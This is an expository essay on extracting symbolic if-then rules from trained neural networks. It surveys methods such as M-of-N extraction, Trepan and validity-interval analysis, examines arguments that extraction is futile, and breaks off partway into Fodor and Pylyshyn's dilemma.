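# Is Extracting Rules from Neural Networks Futile? The Argument from How Networks and Symbolic Systems Differ

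## Neural networks, symbolic systems and rule extraction

Rule extraction means producing a symbolic description, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, from a trained neural network. It dates from the late 1980s, when researchers had networks that performed well but were hard to interpret. Some philosophers and AI researchers consider it futile. They argue that a network computes with numbers spread over many units, while a symbolic system applies explicit rules to discrete symbols. They conclude that the two differ so deeply that any "extracted" rules must be absent from the network, imposed by the observer, or useless.

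### Neural networks

A neural network is a system of simple units that pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. Each unit has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming number by its connection's weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. In the simplest case, the activation is 1 if the total reaches the threshold (the unit "fires") and 0 otherwise. Many networks use a smooth version of this step, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the total minus the threshold. The activation is then near 1 when the total is far above the threshold and near 0 when it is far below. Positive weights push a unit towards firing, and negative weights push it away from firing.

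Units are usually arranged in layers. Input units represent the facts of a case, output units represent the answer, and hidden units lie between them. A network without hidden units can only classify cases by a single weighted sum of the inputs, so it can't represent even a condition like "exactly one of these two inputs is on". Hidden units combine the inputs into new features that the output units can use.

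Networks learn their weights from examples instead of having people set them by hand. Training starts with arbitrary weights and a set of examples with known answers. For each example, an algorithm called backpropagation measures the error at the output, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the network often handles new examples well, including in tasks that people do not know how to program explicitly. Training produces a set of numbers, hundreds or thousands of them in the networks of the 1990s and vastly more today.

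The number of parameters is only part of what makes a network hard to interpret. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, points out that the effect of one input often depends on the values of others, so no single weight can be interpreted alone. He adds that hidden units often learn distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items. For example, three hidden units might have the values 1, 1, 0 for a cat, 1, 0, 1 for a dog and 0, 1, 1 for a canary, so that no single unit identifies the cat. The first unit, which is active for the cat and the dog, could be read as a "mammal" unit, but in a real network the groupings often match no concept that a person would use.

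### Symbolic systems

A symbolic system applies explicit rules to discrete symbols according to their form. One rule might be "if it is raining and there is no roof, then the floor is wet". A program can apply this rule without understanding rain or floors, because it only checks whether the symbols in the if-part are among the facts it holds and, if they are, adds the symbol in the then-part. In their review of the field, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) say that a symbolic representation has a set of symbols, a grammar that combines them in possibly endless ways, and a meaning for each symbol and each permitted combination. In their view, the arrays of numbers inside a typical network are not symbolic, because they have a fixed size and a single entry in a distributed representation means almost nothing by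 itself.

Expert systems, the classic application, store specialists' knowledge as rules and chain the rules together to reach a conclusion. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) includes a small rule base for recognizing promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme binds so that the reading of a gene can begin. The top rule classifies a sequence as a promoter if it has "contact" and "conformation". Another rule infers contact if two particular regions of the sequence both meet their conditions. Further rules list the letter patterns that meet each region's conditions, and one of these requires the letters TATAAT starting fourteen positions before the gene. A program checks the letters, then the regions, then contact, and so on up to the conclusion. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can trace the chain back to see which rule produced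 it.

This rule base also failed. Towell and Shavlik ran it on 106 sequences, half of them real promoters, and it did not recognise a single promoter. The rules required a perfect match to patterns from the biological literature. Those patterns give the most probable letter at each position, but hardly any real promoter has the most probable letter at every position.

### Extracting rules from a network

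Craven defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictive behaviour. Ciatto and colleagues likewise ask for symbolic knowledge that reflects the trained system's behaviour. Neither definition requires the rules to mirror the system's internal workings.

One unit is enough to show the idea. It has three yes/no inputs, A, B and C, with weights 3, 2 and 2, and it fires when the sum reaches 4. Three inputs allow only eight cases:

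| Inputs that are on | Sum | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | silent | silent |
| A | 3 | silent | silent |
| B | 2 | silent | silent |
| C | 2 | silent | silent |
| A and B | 5 | fires | fires |
| A and C | 5 | fires | fires |
| B and C | 4 | fires | silent |
| A, B and C | 7 | fires | fires |

With the threshold at 4, the unit fires exactly when at least two of its three inputs are on, even though their weights are unequal. The unit therefore computes a 2-of-3 rule, an example of an M-of-N rule, which has the form "at least M of these N conditions hold."

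Raising the threshold to 5 without changing the weights excludes the case of B and C without A, so the unit now computes "A and at least one of B and C". The old 2-of-3 rule still gives the right output in seven of the eight possible cases. A test on a sample that lacked the eighth case would show perfect agreement even though the rule is wrong.

An M-of-N rule adds no logical power, since ordinary rules can always replace it. The 2-of-3 rule is equivalent to three rules, "if A and B", "if A and C" and "if B and C". But a 5-of-10 rule is equivalent to 252 ordinary rules, so whether a person can understand the result depends a good deal on the notation.

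Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) sorted rule-extraction methods into families in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, and later reviews still use their labels.

Decompositional methods derive rules from a network's weights. For each hidden and output unit, they look for combinations of inputs that are sure to make it fire and write these as rules. They then combine the rules into a description of the whole network. For the three-input unit with weights 3, 2 and 2 and threshold 4, such a method finds that any two active inputs make the unit fire but no single input does. These methods rely on treating each unit as either on or off, and their results are easiest to understand when each hidden unit represents something a person can name.

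Pedagogical methods ignore the network's weights. They feed in cases, record the outputs and fit rules to the results. Eight queries cover every possible input to the three-input unit. With thirty yes/no inputs there are more than a billion cases, so the method has to choose which to try. Craven's algorithm, Trepan, uses the outputs to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. Because Trepan needs only outputs, it works on any trained classifier, neural or not.

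Eclectic methods combine the two approaches by examining the inside of the network but producing rules that relate its inputs directly to its outputs. The categories have no sharp boundaries, and reviewers classify some methods differently.

Andrews and colleagues also set four aims for the extracted rules, which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called the prevailing standard of the field. Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the rules give the same output as the network, right or wrong. Rules are consistent if those extracted after separate training runs classify new cases the same way. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each. The unit with threshold 5 shows how accuracy and fidelity can differ. If the correct classification is 2-of-3, the 2-of-3 rule has perfect accuracy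 but imperfect fidelity, because the unit gets one case wrong.

### Why people wanted rules

For many users, the main reason to extract rules was to check the network. In medical diagnosis, for example, Craven says people want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they rely on it. A related reason was to explain individual decisions. Andrews and colleagues thought that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain themselves, and Ciatto and colleagues add that the law may require a doctor or lender to justify a decision that software suggested.

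Extracted rules can also be transferred to other systems. Towell and Shavlik called it "all but impossible" to transfer what a network has learned directly to a system that is not a network, whereas an expert system can use an if-then rule unchanged. They compared a trained network to Fermat, who announced a wonderful proof but did not write it down. Specialists can sometimes learn about their own subject from the rules. In the promoter work, the trained network no longer used the "conformation" rules, and Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the biological hypothesis behind those rules had overstated the importance of the DNA outside the two contact regions.

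The most ambitious motive for extracting rules was to combine neural and symbolic AI. Towell and Shavlik translated a rule base into a network, trained the network on examples to correct the rules, and then extracted the corrected rules.

### Early methods and the field now

Zhou traces rule extraction to Stephen Gallant, who in 1988 built expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base and wrote a routine that extracted rules to explain the systems' conclusions. Many methods followed in the 1990s, including some that extracted finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states) from networks that process sequences. Two methods from that decade matter for the later argument.

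Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method is decompositional. For each unit, it groups connections with similar weights and gives every member the group's average weight. It then deletes groups that cannot affect whether the unit fires, or that are not needed for any training example. With the weights frozen, it retrains the thresholds to correct errors introduced by these changes, writes each unit as a rule, and simplifies the rule where possible. In their illustration, a unit has seven incoming connections, four with weights around 1.1 and three around 6.1. The four weak connections together supply at most 4.4, which is never enough to make up for a missing strong one, so the method deletes them and produces a 2-of-3 rule over the strong connections.

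On the promoter problem, the method turned a network of about 3,000 connections into nine rules, which gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples. The figure was 93% on a second DNA problem, finding the points where a cell cuts surplus DNA out of a gene's message. On new examples, the promoter rules were about as accurate as the network. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky", since several contain weighted sums, but the M-of-N form suited the biology because an enzyme can bind at several points, and a promoter works if enough of the bonds form. However, the test was easier than it would have been with ordinary networks, because theirs had started out as rules and most of the hidden units had names before training began. The method also assumes that training leaves the meaning of those units largely unchanged.

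In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun addressed the ordinary case, in which single hidden units do not stand for clear logical entities. He argued that translating a network unit by unit fails in this case, and he proposed testing rules against the network as a whole. His technique, validity-interval analysis, gives each unit a range of possible activations. To test the rule "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the class is X", Thrun assumed that the inputs lie in those ranges but the output is not X. He then narrowed the ranges layer by layer, forwards and backwards, using linear programming (a standard way of finding the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows). If the ranges contradict one another, no such input exists, and the rule holds for the network without exception.

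The three-input unit with threshold 4 illustrates the principle. When A and B are both on, the sum lies between 5 and 7 for any value of C from 0 to 1. It always reaches the threshold, which proves the rule "if A and B, the unit fires". The proof fails for "if A, the unit fires" because the sum then ranges from 3 to 7 and can fall below 4.

Thrun applied the method to a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, where some positions would drive the arm into its table. Starting from one safe position, he widened the permitted range of each joint as long as the proof still held. Only two of the ten joint limits remained. Under the resulting rule, which covers 17.1% of all positions, the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and the third is at most 27.3 degrees. The method does not accept false rules, but it can miss true ones because it handles the layers of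 weights one at a time and so narrows the ranges too cautiously. Reviewers disagree on how to classify the method. Zhou calls it pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) call it eclectic in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 81 methods for feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output. Research declined after the 1990s and has revived in recent years with the wider interest in making AI interpretable. Ciatto and colleagues also included other kinds of trained predictor and counted 132 methods. Nearly half of these are pedagogical. Most produce lists of rules built from true-or-false conditions on single features, and most extract them from classifiers that work on tables of data. They found working software for only 27. These classifiers are very different from the systems that now dominate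 AI, and success on small tables is little evidence that large networks contain rules at all.

Some newer work designs networks so that rules are easy to extract. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks from which, under stated conditions, a logical formula can be read exactly. By contrast, it says, extracting rules after ordinary training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". That claim is too general. The three-input unit has an exact rule whether or not its designer intended it to, and Craven notes that a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes, because the number of possible inputs is finite.

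The other line of work extracts rules from language models, as in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026). *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules in the attention layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These layers combine information from different places in a text. Fairly simple rules approximated some of the features in these layers reasonably well, but other features were hard to describe with any concise rule.

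## The argument for futility, premise by premise

The argument starts from the premise that a trained network produces its outputs by numerical operations on activity spread over many units, and not by applying rules to symbols. Nobody disputes the numerical operations, but denying that the network applies rules is a stronger claim. A computer running an expert system also works by physical operations, namely changes of voltage, yet it applies rules to symbols because the voltages carry out the program. A network's numerical operations might carry out rules in the same way. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) recounts that in 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two defenders of symbolic theories of the mind, argued that networks offer at best "mere implementations" of symbolic systems. Anyone who accepts the premise has to reject that possibility, and the fact that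 networks work by numerical operations is not enough reason to reject it.

Even if the premise is true, it does not directly follow that extracting rules is futile. There are three ways to reach that conclusion, and each needs a step beyond the premise.

### Absence

1. A trained network does not work by applying rules to symbols.
2. Nobody can extract a rule from a network unless some structure inside the network carries that rule.
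3. A system that does not work by rules contains no such structure.
4. So there are no rules to extract, and anything an extraction method produces comes from the method.

The unstated assumption here is that if a network does not work by rules, no rule truly describes it. This is false because a rule can describe a system's behaviour without being part of how the system works. For example, no part of the three-input unit with weights 3, 2 and 2 and threshold 4 stores or uses the 2-of-3 rule, yet the rule is true of the unit in every case.

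A proponent can reply, with some justification, that people hoped for more than rules that match the outputs. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, notes that rules can reach the same conclusions as a network without using the same reasoning, which matters in a legal case, where the reasoning counts as much as the result. But Craven defined extraction as approximating a network's predictive behaviour, and for that task step 2 is false. Step 2 is plausible only for the more ambitious task of recovering the network's reasoning. Even for that task, step 3 needs evidence, because a network that stores no rule as a string of symbols could still contain a part that performs the rule's function.

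Philosophers with similar views have defended narrower claims. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that a network with distributed storage has no separate internal item for each belief. A dissertation, *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, rejects the common view that networks lack explicit rules and denies only that they implement tacit ones (roughly, rules that a system has without representing them explicitly).

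Researchers still treat the question as open for particular networks. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) asks whether a network's particular trained weights keep an explicit algorithmic meaning. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the widespread intuition that some networks do not really implement some algorithms, and traces it to ideas about good explanation. For example, if a network has learned a general algorithm for comparing objects, that algorithm should also predict how the network handles a new version of the task with shapes and arrows. On this account, saying that a rule is not really in the network may mean little more than that the rule predicts nothing new, which an experiment can check.

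### Arbitrariness

1. A trained network works on numbers and not on symbols, so its activity does not come already divided into symbols.
2. Rules need discrete symbols, so an observer has to decide which activity counts as which symbol.
3. Different decisions lead to different rules.
4. Nothing in the network favours one decision over the others.
5. So the extracted rules reflect the observer's decision and not a fact about the network.

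Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confirm. Give the three-input unit the smooth logistic activation instead of the all-or-nothing one. With threshold 4, its activation is 0.02 when no input is on, 0.12 for B or C alone, 0.27 for A alone, 0.50 for B and C, 0.73 for A with either of the others, and 0.95 for all three. To write a rule for when the unit is "on", someone has to choose a cut-off:

| Cut-off for "on" | Resulting rule |
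|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, or both B and C |
| 0.4 | at least two of A, B and C |
| 0.6 | A, and at least one of B and C |
| 0.9 | A, B and C |

All four rules are exactly right for their own cut-off. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) finds the same kind of choice in many systems that combine networks with logic, since each depends on a mapping from the network's states to meanings. According to the *Summary of panel discussion at IJCNN'2000* (2000), the computer scientist Alessandro Sperduti called the representation of symbolic rules "in principle arbitrary" with respect to a network's neurons. He still thought it meaningful to look for such rules where a network has learned a discrete function.

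Step 4 is the weak point, because some cut-offs are better than others even when an observer chooses them. Suppose the unit feeds a second unit that fires only if it receives at least 0.6. Then a cut-off of 0.6 predicts what the second unit will do, while a cut-off of 0.2 does not. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) generalises this reply by arguing that different observers may label a hidden activation differently, but its effect on later activations is part of the system's own organisation. The reply is weaker if the second unit is also smooth, because every small difference in activation then has some effect and no single cut-off captures them all. John Kolen raised this kind of objection to the automata that researchers extracted from sequence-processing networks.

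A recent version of the argument relies on the number of explanations that fit a network instead of on cut-offs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that any circuit in a network is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that changing the variables of the description produces another interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and denies that a network has a single correct explanation. Large networks contain redundant pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well.

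But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not conclude that observers make explanations up. Once researchers fix which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will accept and how they measure error, the explanation with the lowest average error is the best, and which one that is depends on the network. Several may tie, and researchers should then report all of them, but they can still rule out every explanation with a higher average error.

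### Cost

1. A network's output depends on many small numerical influences and not on a few discrete conditions.
2. An exact symbolic description has to cover every combination of influences that matters, and the number of combinations can double with each added input.
3. A description short enough to use leaves some influences out and gets some cases wrong.
4. So extraction produces either something too long to use or something inexact.
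5. Neither is worth having.

Frosst and Hinton, and more recently Hendrycks and Hiscott, have raised versions of this objection. It assumes that the number of combinations becomes unmanageable in the particular network being studied, but the premise shows only that this can happen. It also assumes that inexact rules are worthless. The promoter rules are evidence against that, because Towell and Shavlik drew a biological conclusion from them even though they were slightly inexact.

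*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) offers a way to make the first assumption precise. A complete list of a network's weight matrices is a kind of algorithm, but an uninformative one. A program P has an "f-succinct" algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where the function f sets how much shorter than P the algorithm must be. Whether a network has such an algorithm depends on the particular network, and we can't tell just from the fact that it works by numerical operations.

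In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) searched for M-of-N rules in image classifiers, one layer at a time. In the inner layers they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. In the final layer, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units often reached over 99% accuracy. The premise that networks work by numerical operations is true of every layer, so it cannot explain why simple, accurate rules were harder to find in the inner layers than in the final one.

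### Why the three need different answers

An expert system with ten million rules stores them in memory, using symbols its designers fixed. Nobody could read all the rules, so only the argument about effort applies to it. The all-or-nothing unit has a short, exact rule and discrete states, but no part of it stores the rule, so only the argument about absence applies. The logistic unit has several short rules, and the only difficulty is choosing among them.

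According to the absence argument, a network has too little structure for any rule, whereas on the arbitrariness argument it supports too many rules equally well. A person can accept both if "supports" means only that a rule matches the network's behavior from outside. Finding an inner structure that carries a rule would refute the absence argument but not the arbitrariness argument, since dividing the network's activity another way might reveal another structure.

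The three objections therefore need different answers. One can answer the absence objection by arguing that a description can be true without an inner carrier, or by looking for the carrier by changing the network's inner states and checking whether the effects match the rule's predictions. Answering the arbitrariness objection requires showing that the network's own workings favour some divisions. The third objection, that an exact description exists but is too long, can be answered by producing a short and accurate set of rules. Faster computers and better search methods could help with that, but they could not persuade proponents of the first two objections, who deny that there is any fact to find.

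Odense tries to reduce the whole dispute to one of practical difficulty. Like Craven, he finds that rules can describe a finite-valued network exactly, and he adds that they can describe a continuous feedforward network to any desired precision. This answers the claim that no rule truly describes a network. But his proof for the finite case lists every configuration of the network in what he calls a giant lookup table, which is unlikely to show the reasoning behind an answer. For continuous units, someone must first divide the range of activations, so the worry about arbitrary divisions remains.

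### Three claims that resemble it

"Networks cannot reason" is a claim about ability. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that networks now produce behaviours that researchers once took as evidence that a mind manipulates symbols. Someone who thinks rule extraction is futile can accept this and maintain that the networks reason well without rules. The paper also suggests that a symbolic system may correctly describe the problem a mind solves even if the mind does not solve it symbolically. Someone who applies that view to artificial networks can accept that they do not work symbolically and still deny that extracting rules from them is futile.

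Objections to a particular explanation tool are a separate matter. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had deliberately run many tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activity had some success at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, although the model had learned nothing. Researchers can catch many such errors by running the same tool on a random network and comparing the results. But even careful statistics cannot help them choose between explanations that fit equally well, and only that problem resembles the arbitrariness argument.

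Some people say only that present networks are too big. Odense lists this separately as the practical argument: with so many parameters and such distributed activity, extraction is unlikely to work. That complaint lapses for a small network, whereas absence and arbitrariness arise for a single unit. Cost is not the same as size either. The promoter network had thousands of connections and still yielded a short set of rules. Conversely, a network with twenty inputs and twenty hidden units can detect whether an odd number of its inputs are on, and an exact list of ordinary if-then rules for this has 524,288 entries. (In a notation that allows counting, one line is enough.)

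### Who has held it, and Roy's different argument

Defenders of the full conclusion are hard to find. Odense and d'Avila Garcez report that distributed representation led "many" to regard extraction from the hidden units of large networks as a dead end, but they cite only one paper, by Frosst and Hinton. Odense describes a philosophical argument that extraction is futile because networks and symbolic systems work so differently, but he names nobody who holds it where he states it. Paul Smolensky, the best-known theorist of the difference, held that exact laws exist only below the level of concepts, which leaves room for approximate rules at that level.

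In *On connectionism, rule extraction, and brain-like learning* (2000), Asim Roy of Arizona State University argued that rule extraction relies on procedures that connectionism does not allow. He defended this view at the panel where Sperduti spoke. Roy started from a common belief that the rules people use lie in the brain's connections, and that people put a rule into words by reading it from there. He did not deny that networks can hold rules, but he asked what could read them.

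Roy wrote in his panel summary that "connectionism forgot about the need to extract rules." As he presents the theory, a trained network only takes inputs and returns outputs, and its rules are not among the outputs. Control is also local, meaning that only the individual cells can read or change connection strengths. The theory therefore does not allow an outside procedure to read the weights and write down rules. It also cannot explain how people state the rules that their brains contain.

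Roy used this to argue against connectionism, not against rule extraction. He proposed that some parts of the brain control others, and cited evidence about neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. He added that connectionist algorithms such as backpropagation already depend on unacknowledged control of this kind. In his 2000 paper, he even predicted "far better" extraction algorithms once researchers accept the idea, so it is wrong to cite him as believing that extraction is futile. He later called some connectionist ideas "logically flawed" in *On Neural Networks, Connectionism and Brain-Like Learning* (2002) and developed the theory of controllers in *Connectionism, Controllers, and a Brain Theory* (2008).

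His argument also has a limited scope. In *On connectionism and rule extraction* (2002), Roy says that engineers extract rules to understand a network's decisions, while some researchers do so to show that networks merely implement symbolic systems. His objection doesn't apply to the engineers, because they stand outside the network and can read any weight they like. It also doesn't apply to pedagogical methods, which use only inputs and outputs. *Connectionism Reconsidered* also questions whether networks trained with backpropagation are brain-like. If they are not, limits on what one part of a brain can read from another tell us little about them.

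The other panelists disagreed about whether connectionism was ever so strict. Lee Giles replied that rules and logic had been part of connectionism since the 1940s. Dan Levine thought Roy should have asked which form of connectionism allows extraction, and Noel Sharkey denied that the field had a single coherent philosophy. Ron Sun, by contrast, announced the "death knell of strong connectionism". John Taylor accepted that a range of techniques extract rules from artificial networks but saw no similar extractors in the brain. Stefan Wermter remarked that people who build knowledge-based systems might not care whether extracting rules counts as part of connectionism.

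## Whether exact laws exist only below the level of concepts

The arguments from absence, arbitrariness and cost all assume that networks and symbolic systems work in fundamentally different ways. Decades before anyone tried to extract rules, logicians showed that rules can express whatever a network of all-or-nothing units computes. For these networks, the assumption is therefore false if it means that some of them compute things no set of rules could express.

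### What networks and symbolic systems can compute

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts studied networks of all-or-nothing threshold units as a simplified model of the brain. They showed that such networks can compute any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". A unit with two inputs of weight 1 computes "A and B" if its threshold is 2, and "A or B" if its threshold is 1. A unit with one input of weight −1 and a threshold of 0 computes "not A", because the sum is 0 when A is off and −1 when A is on. Such units can be combined to compute more complicated formulas, such as "exactly one of A and B". One hidden unit computes "A or B", another computes "A and B", and an output unit with a threshold of 1 subtracts the second unit's activation from the first's.

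The translation also works in reverse. Every threshold unit with on/off inputs computes some logical formula, just as the three-input unit computes 2-of-3. A network of such units without loops is therefore equivalent to one large formula.

Loops give a network memory. Suppose a unit has an outside input A and a connection from its own output back to itself, both with weight 1, and a threshold of 1. The unit stays silent until A comes on, then keeps firing even after A goes off. It has two states, "A has happened" and "A has not happened yet", so it is a finite automaton. In the 1950s the logician Stephen Kleene proved that any network of n all-or-nothing units is a finite automaton, because it has at most 2^n patterns of activity, and the current pattern and input determine the next one. He also proved the converse, that for every finite automaton there is a network that recognises the same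 input sequences.

Digital computers can also simulate networks by storing the activations and weights as numbers, and nearly all networks run this way. Conversely, threshold units can carry out all the operations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland on this point in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, and add that connectionists do not dispute it. Smooth units have infinitely many possible activations, so a computer can only approximate them. But a network on digital hardware stores its numbers to a limited number of digits, so it too has a finite number of states.

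The difference between networks and symbolic systems therefore can't lie in which functions they can compute. These results show that someone could build a network to follow given rules, and that some symbolic description matches any given finite network, though that description might be only a long table of cases. They don't show that any particular trained network works by rules.

### Smolensky's hypotheses

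Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, accepts that networks and digital computers can simulate each other. He calls it a "nonissue" whether the mind's programs are written for one or the other. For him the dispute is about what the parts of the system stand for.

Smolensky is writing about the human mind. A beginner in physics solves problems by consciously following memorised rules, while an expert often just sees the answer. Speaking one's native language and recognising a face are similarly intuitive. Traditional cognitive science assumed that intuition also follows rules, but unconsciously, and that these rules use roughly the same concepts as the beginner's. Smolensky replaces this assumption with three hypotheses about the "intuitive processor", his name for whatever produces skilled behaviour without conscious rules.

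- Hypothesis (8a) is that the state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and that equations determine how these numbers change. The connection weights in the equations hold the system's knowledge.
- Hypothesis (8b) is that the concepts people consciously use correspond to complex patterns over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. Single units do not stand for concepts.
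- Hypothesis (8c) is that "complete, formal, and precise" descriptions of the processor are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level, the level of single units and their connections. They are not generally tractable at the conceptual level.

A model of how children learn the English past tense illustrates (8b). People describe the task using words like "go" and "went", but the model's units represent features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The word "go" is a large pattern over these features.

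In (8c), Smolensky also claims that an analyst can usually work out only approximately how one pattern affects another. The definition of a network specifies exactly how each unit affects the others, but the analyst has to derive the effects of patterns from the units.

The hypotheses also explain why he isn't troubled that each kind of system can simulate the other. When a computer simulates the past-tense model, the program's symbols stand for activations and weights, not for "go" and "went", so the program doesn't provide the kind of rules people want to extract from a network. Conversely, an engineer could translate an expert system into a network. The expert system's rules would then describe the network completely and precisely in terms of concepts, so (8c) would be false of that network. Whether (8c) is true therefore depends on the network, and a general theorem about what machines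 can simulate can't settle it.

Smolensky did not claim to have shown that the hypotheses are true. He called the motivation for looking beyond unconscious rules a "hunch" and expected a substantial test to be at least a decade away. His reasons were practical. Rule-based AI systems seemed too brittle to match human experts, writing down expert knowledge as rules looked hopeless for areas like common sense, and the approach had taught researchers almost nothing about the brain.

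### Three ways a conceptual description can fall short

According to Smolensky, people can still describe an intuitive process at the conceptual level, but the description will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

An incomplete description covers only some of what the system does. "Add -ed to form the past tense" would be an incomplete description of a network that also handles irregular verbs.

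An informal description is qualitative. Smolensky's example is a network of 40 units, each standing for a feature that a room might have. Researchers asked people to describe imagined rooms and set the connections from the statistics of their answers. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network settles into a state in which the room has a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer. It behaves as if it had a stored description of a typical kitchen, although no unit stands for "kitchen". Smolensky considers this kind of description useful for understanding the network but concedes that one might call it merely metaphorical.

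An imprecise description holds only approximately or under ideal conditions. His example here is a network he built with Mary Riley to answer questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Another set represents the combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance. These three quantities can change in 27 combinations, of which the law allows 13. For example, if resistance goes up while current stays the same, voltage has to go up.

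Each connection in this network acts as a soft constraint, which pushes two units towards agreement but can be outweighed by other connections. A "harmony" score measures how well the state of the whole network satisfies all the constraints. The units change their values hundreds of times, partly at random, and the randomness decreases as the network settles towards a state with high harmony. Many small changes add up to larger conclusions, such as that the current has gone down. These conclusions form in essentially the same order as the steps of a rule-based program solving the same problem.

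Smolensky says it can be proved that the network always reaches the correct answer when it has a well-posed question and unlimited time. The laws of circuits then describe its answers exactly, as though they were written down inside it. They are no longer exact when either condition fails. If the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, and in Smolensky's words it "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to". If it has too little time, it makes more mistakes.

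The circuit network shows that hard rules can emerge from soft constraints. It is weak evidence that this happens in trained networks, because Riley and Smolensky built knowledge of the circuit into the network by hand. Soft behaviour by itself also does not distinguish networks from symbolic systems. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick pointed out, in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, that ordinary symbolic models also withdraw conclusions when given new information.

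### The comparison with physics

In Smolensky's analogy, symbolic models relate to network models as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the motion of a thrown ball extremely well but fails for electrons. Quantum mechanics covers both and explains why the classical laws work for the ball.

In his reply to commentators, Smolensky calls the relation between quantum and classical mechanics "refinement" and contrasts it with implementation. One theory refines another if it implies that, in a certain range of circumstances, the other theory's laws hold to a certain degree of approximation. Implementation is the relation between a program and the lower-level process that carries it out exactly. If a computer correctly implements a programming language, then everything that a program in that language specifies will happen. If quantum mechanics implemented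 classical mechanics, classical laws would be exactly true of everything describable in classical terms, and they aren't.

The classical laws become exact in a limit, for instance as masses get very large and speeds get very small. Smolensky lists similar limits for networks. Rules become exact as connection strengths or the number of units grow without bound, as the time for settling or learning grows, or as the overlap between stored patterns shrinks to zero.

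The three-input unit can illustrate the limit for connection strengths. Give it weights of 3, 2 and 2, the smooth logistic activation and a threshold of 3.5. Then multiply the weights and the threshold by the same factor:

| Inputs that are on | Original weights | Three times larger | Ten times larger | 2-of-3 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| B or C alone | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
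| A alone | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1 |
| A and either B or C | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

With the original weights, the 2-of-3 rule is off by as much as 0.38. The worst error falls to 0.18 when the weights are three times larger, and to less than 0.01 when they are ten times larger. The rule is never exactly true of the smooth unit, but anyone who knows the weights can calculate its error in each case.

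An analyst could likewise look for a rule in a larger network, together with the conditions under which it holds. Smolensky sketches how this would work for a thermostat whose switch bounces, an example from computer scientist David Touretzky. The rule "the heating is on whenever the room is colder than the setting" is not strictly true of such a thermostat, but an engineer could write equations for the bouncing and derive from them that the rule is approximately true. The equations would also show how long the bouncing makes the thermostat depart from the rule each time the temperature crosses the setting, and that the rule fails completely if the temperature swings too fast for the thermostat to settle.

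### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought there was no room for an intermediate position like Smolensky's. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think others with related content. It would be strange for someone to understand "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Symbolic theories explain this easily, because the two thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions and the same operations apply to both.

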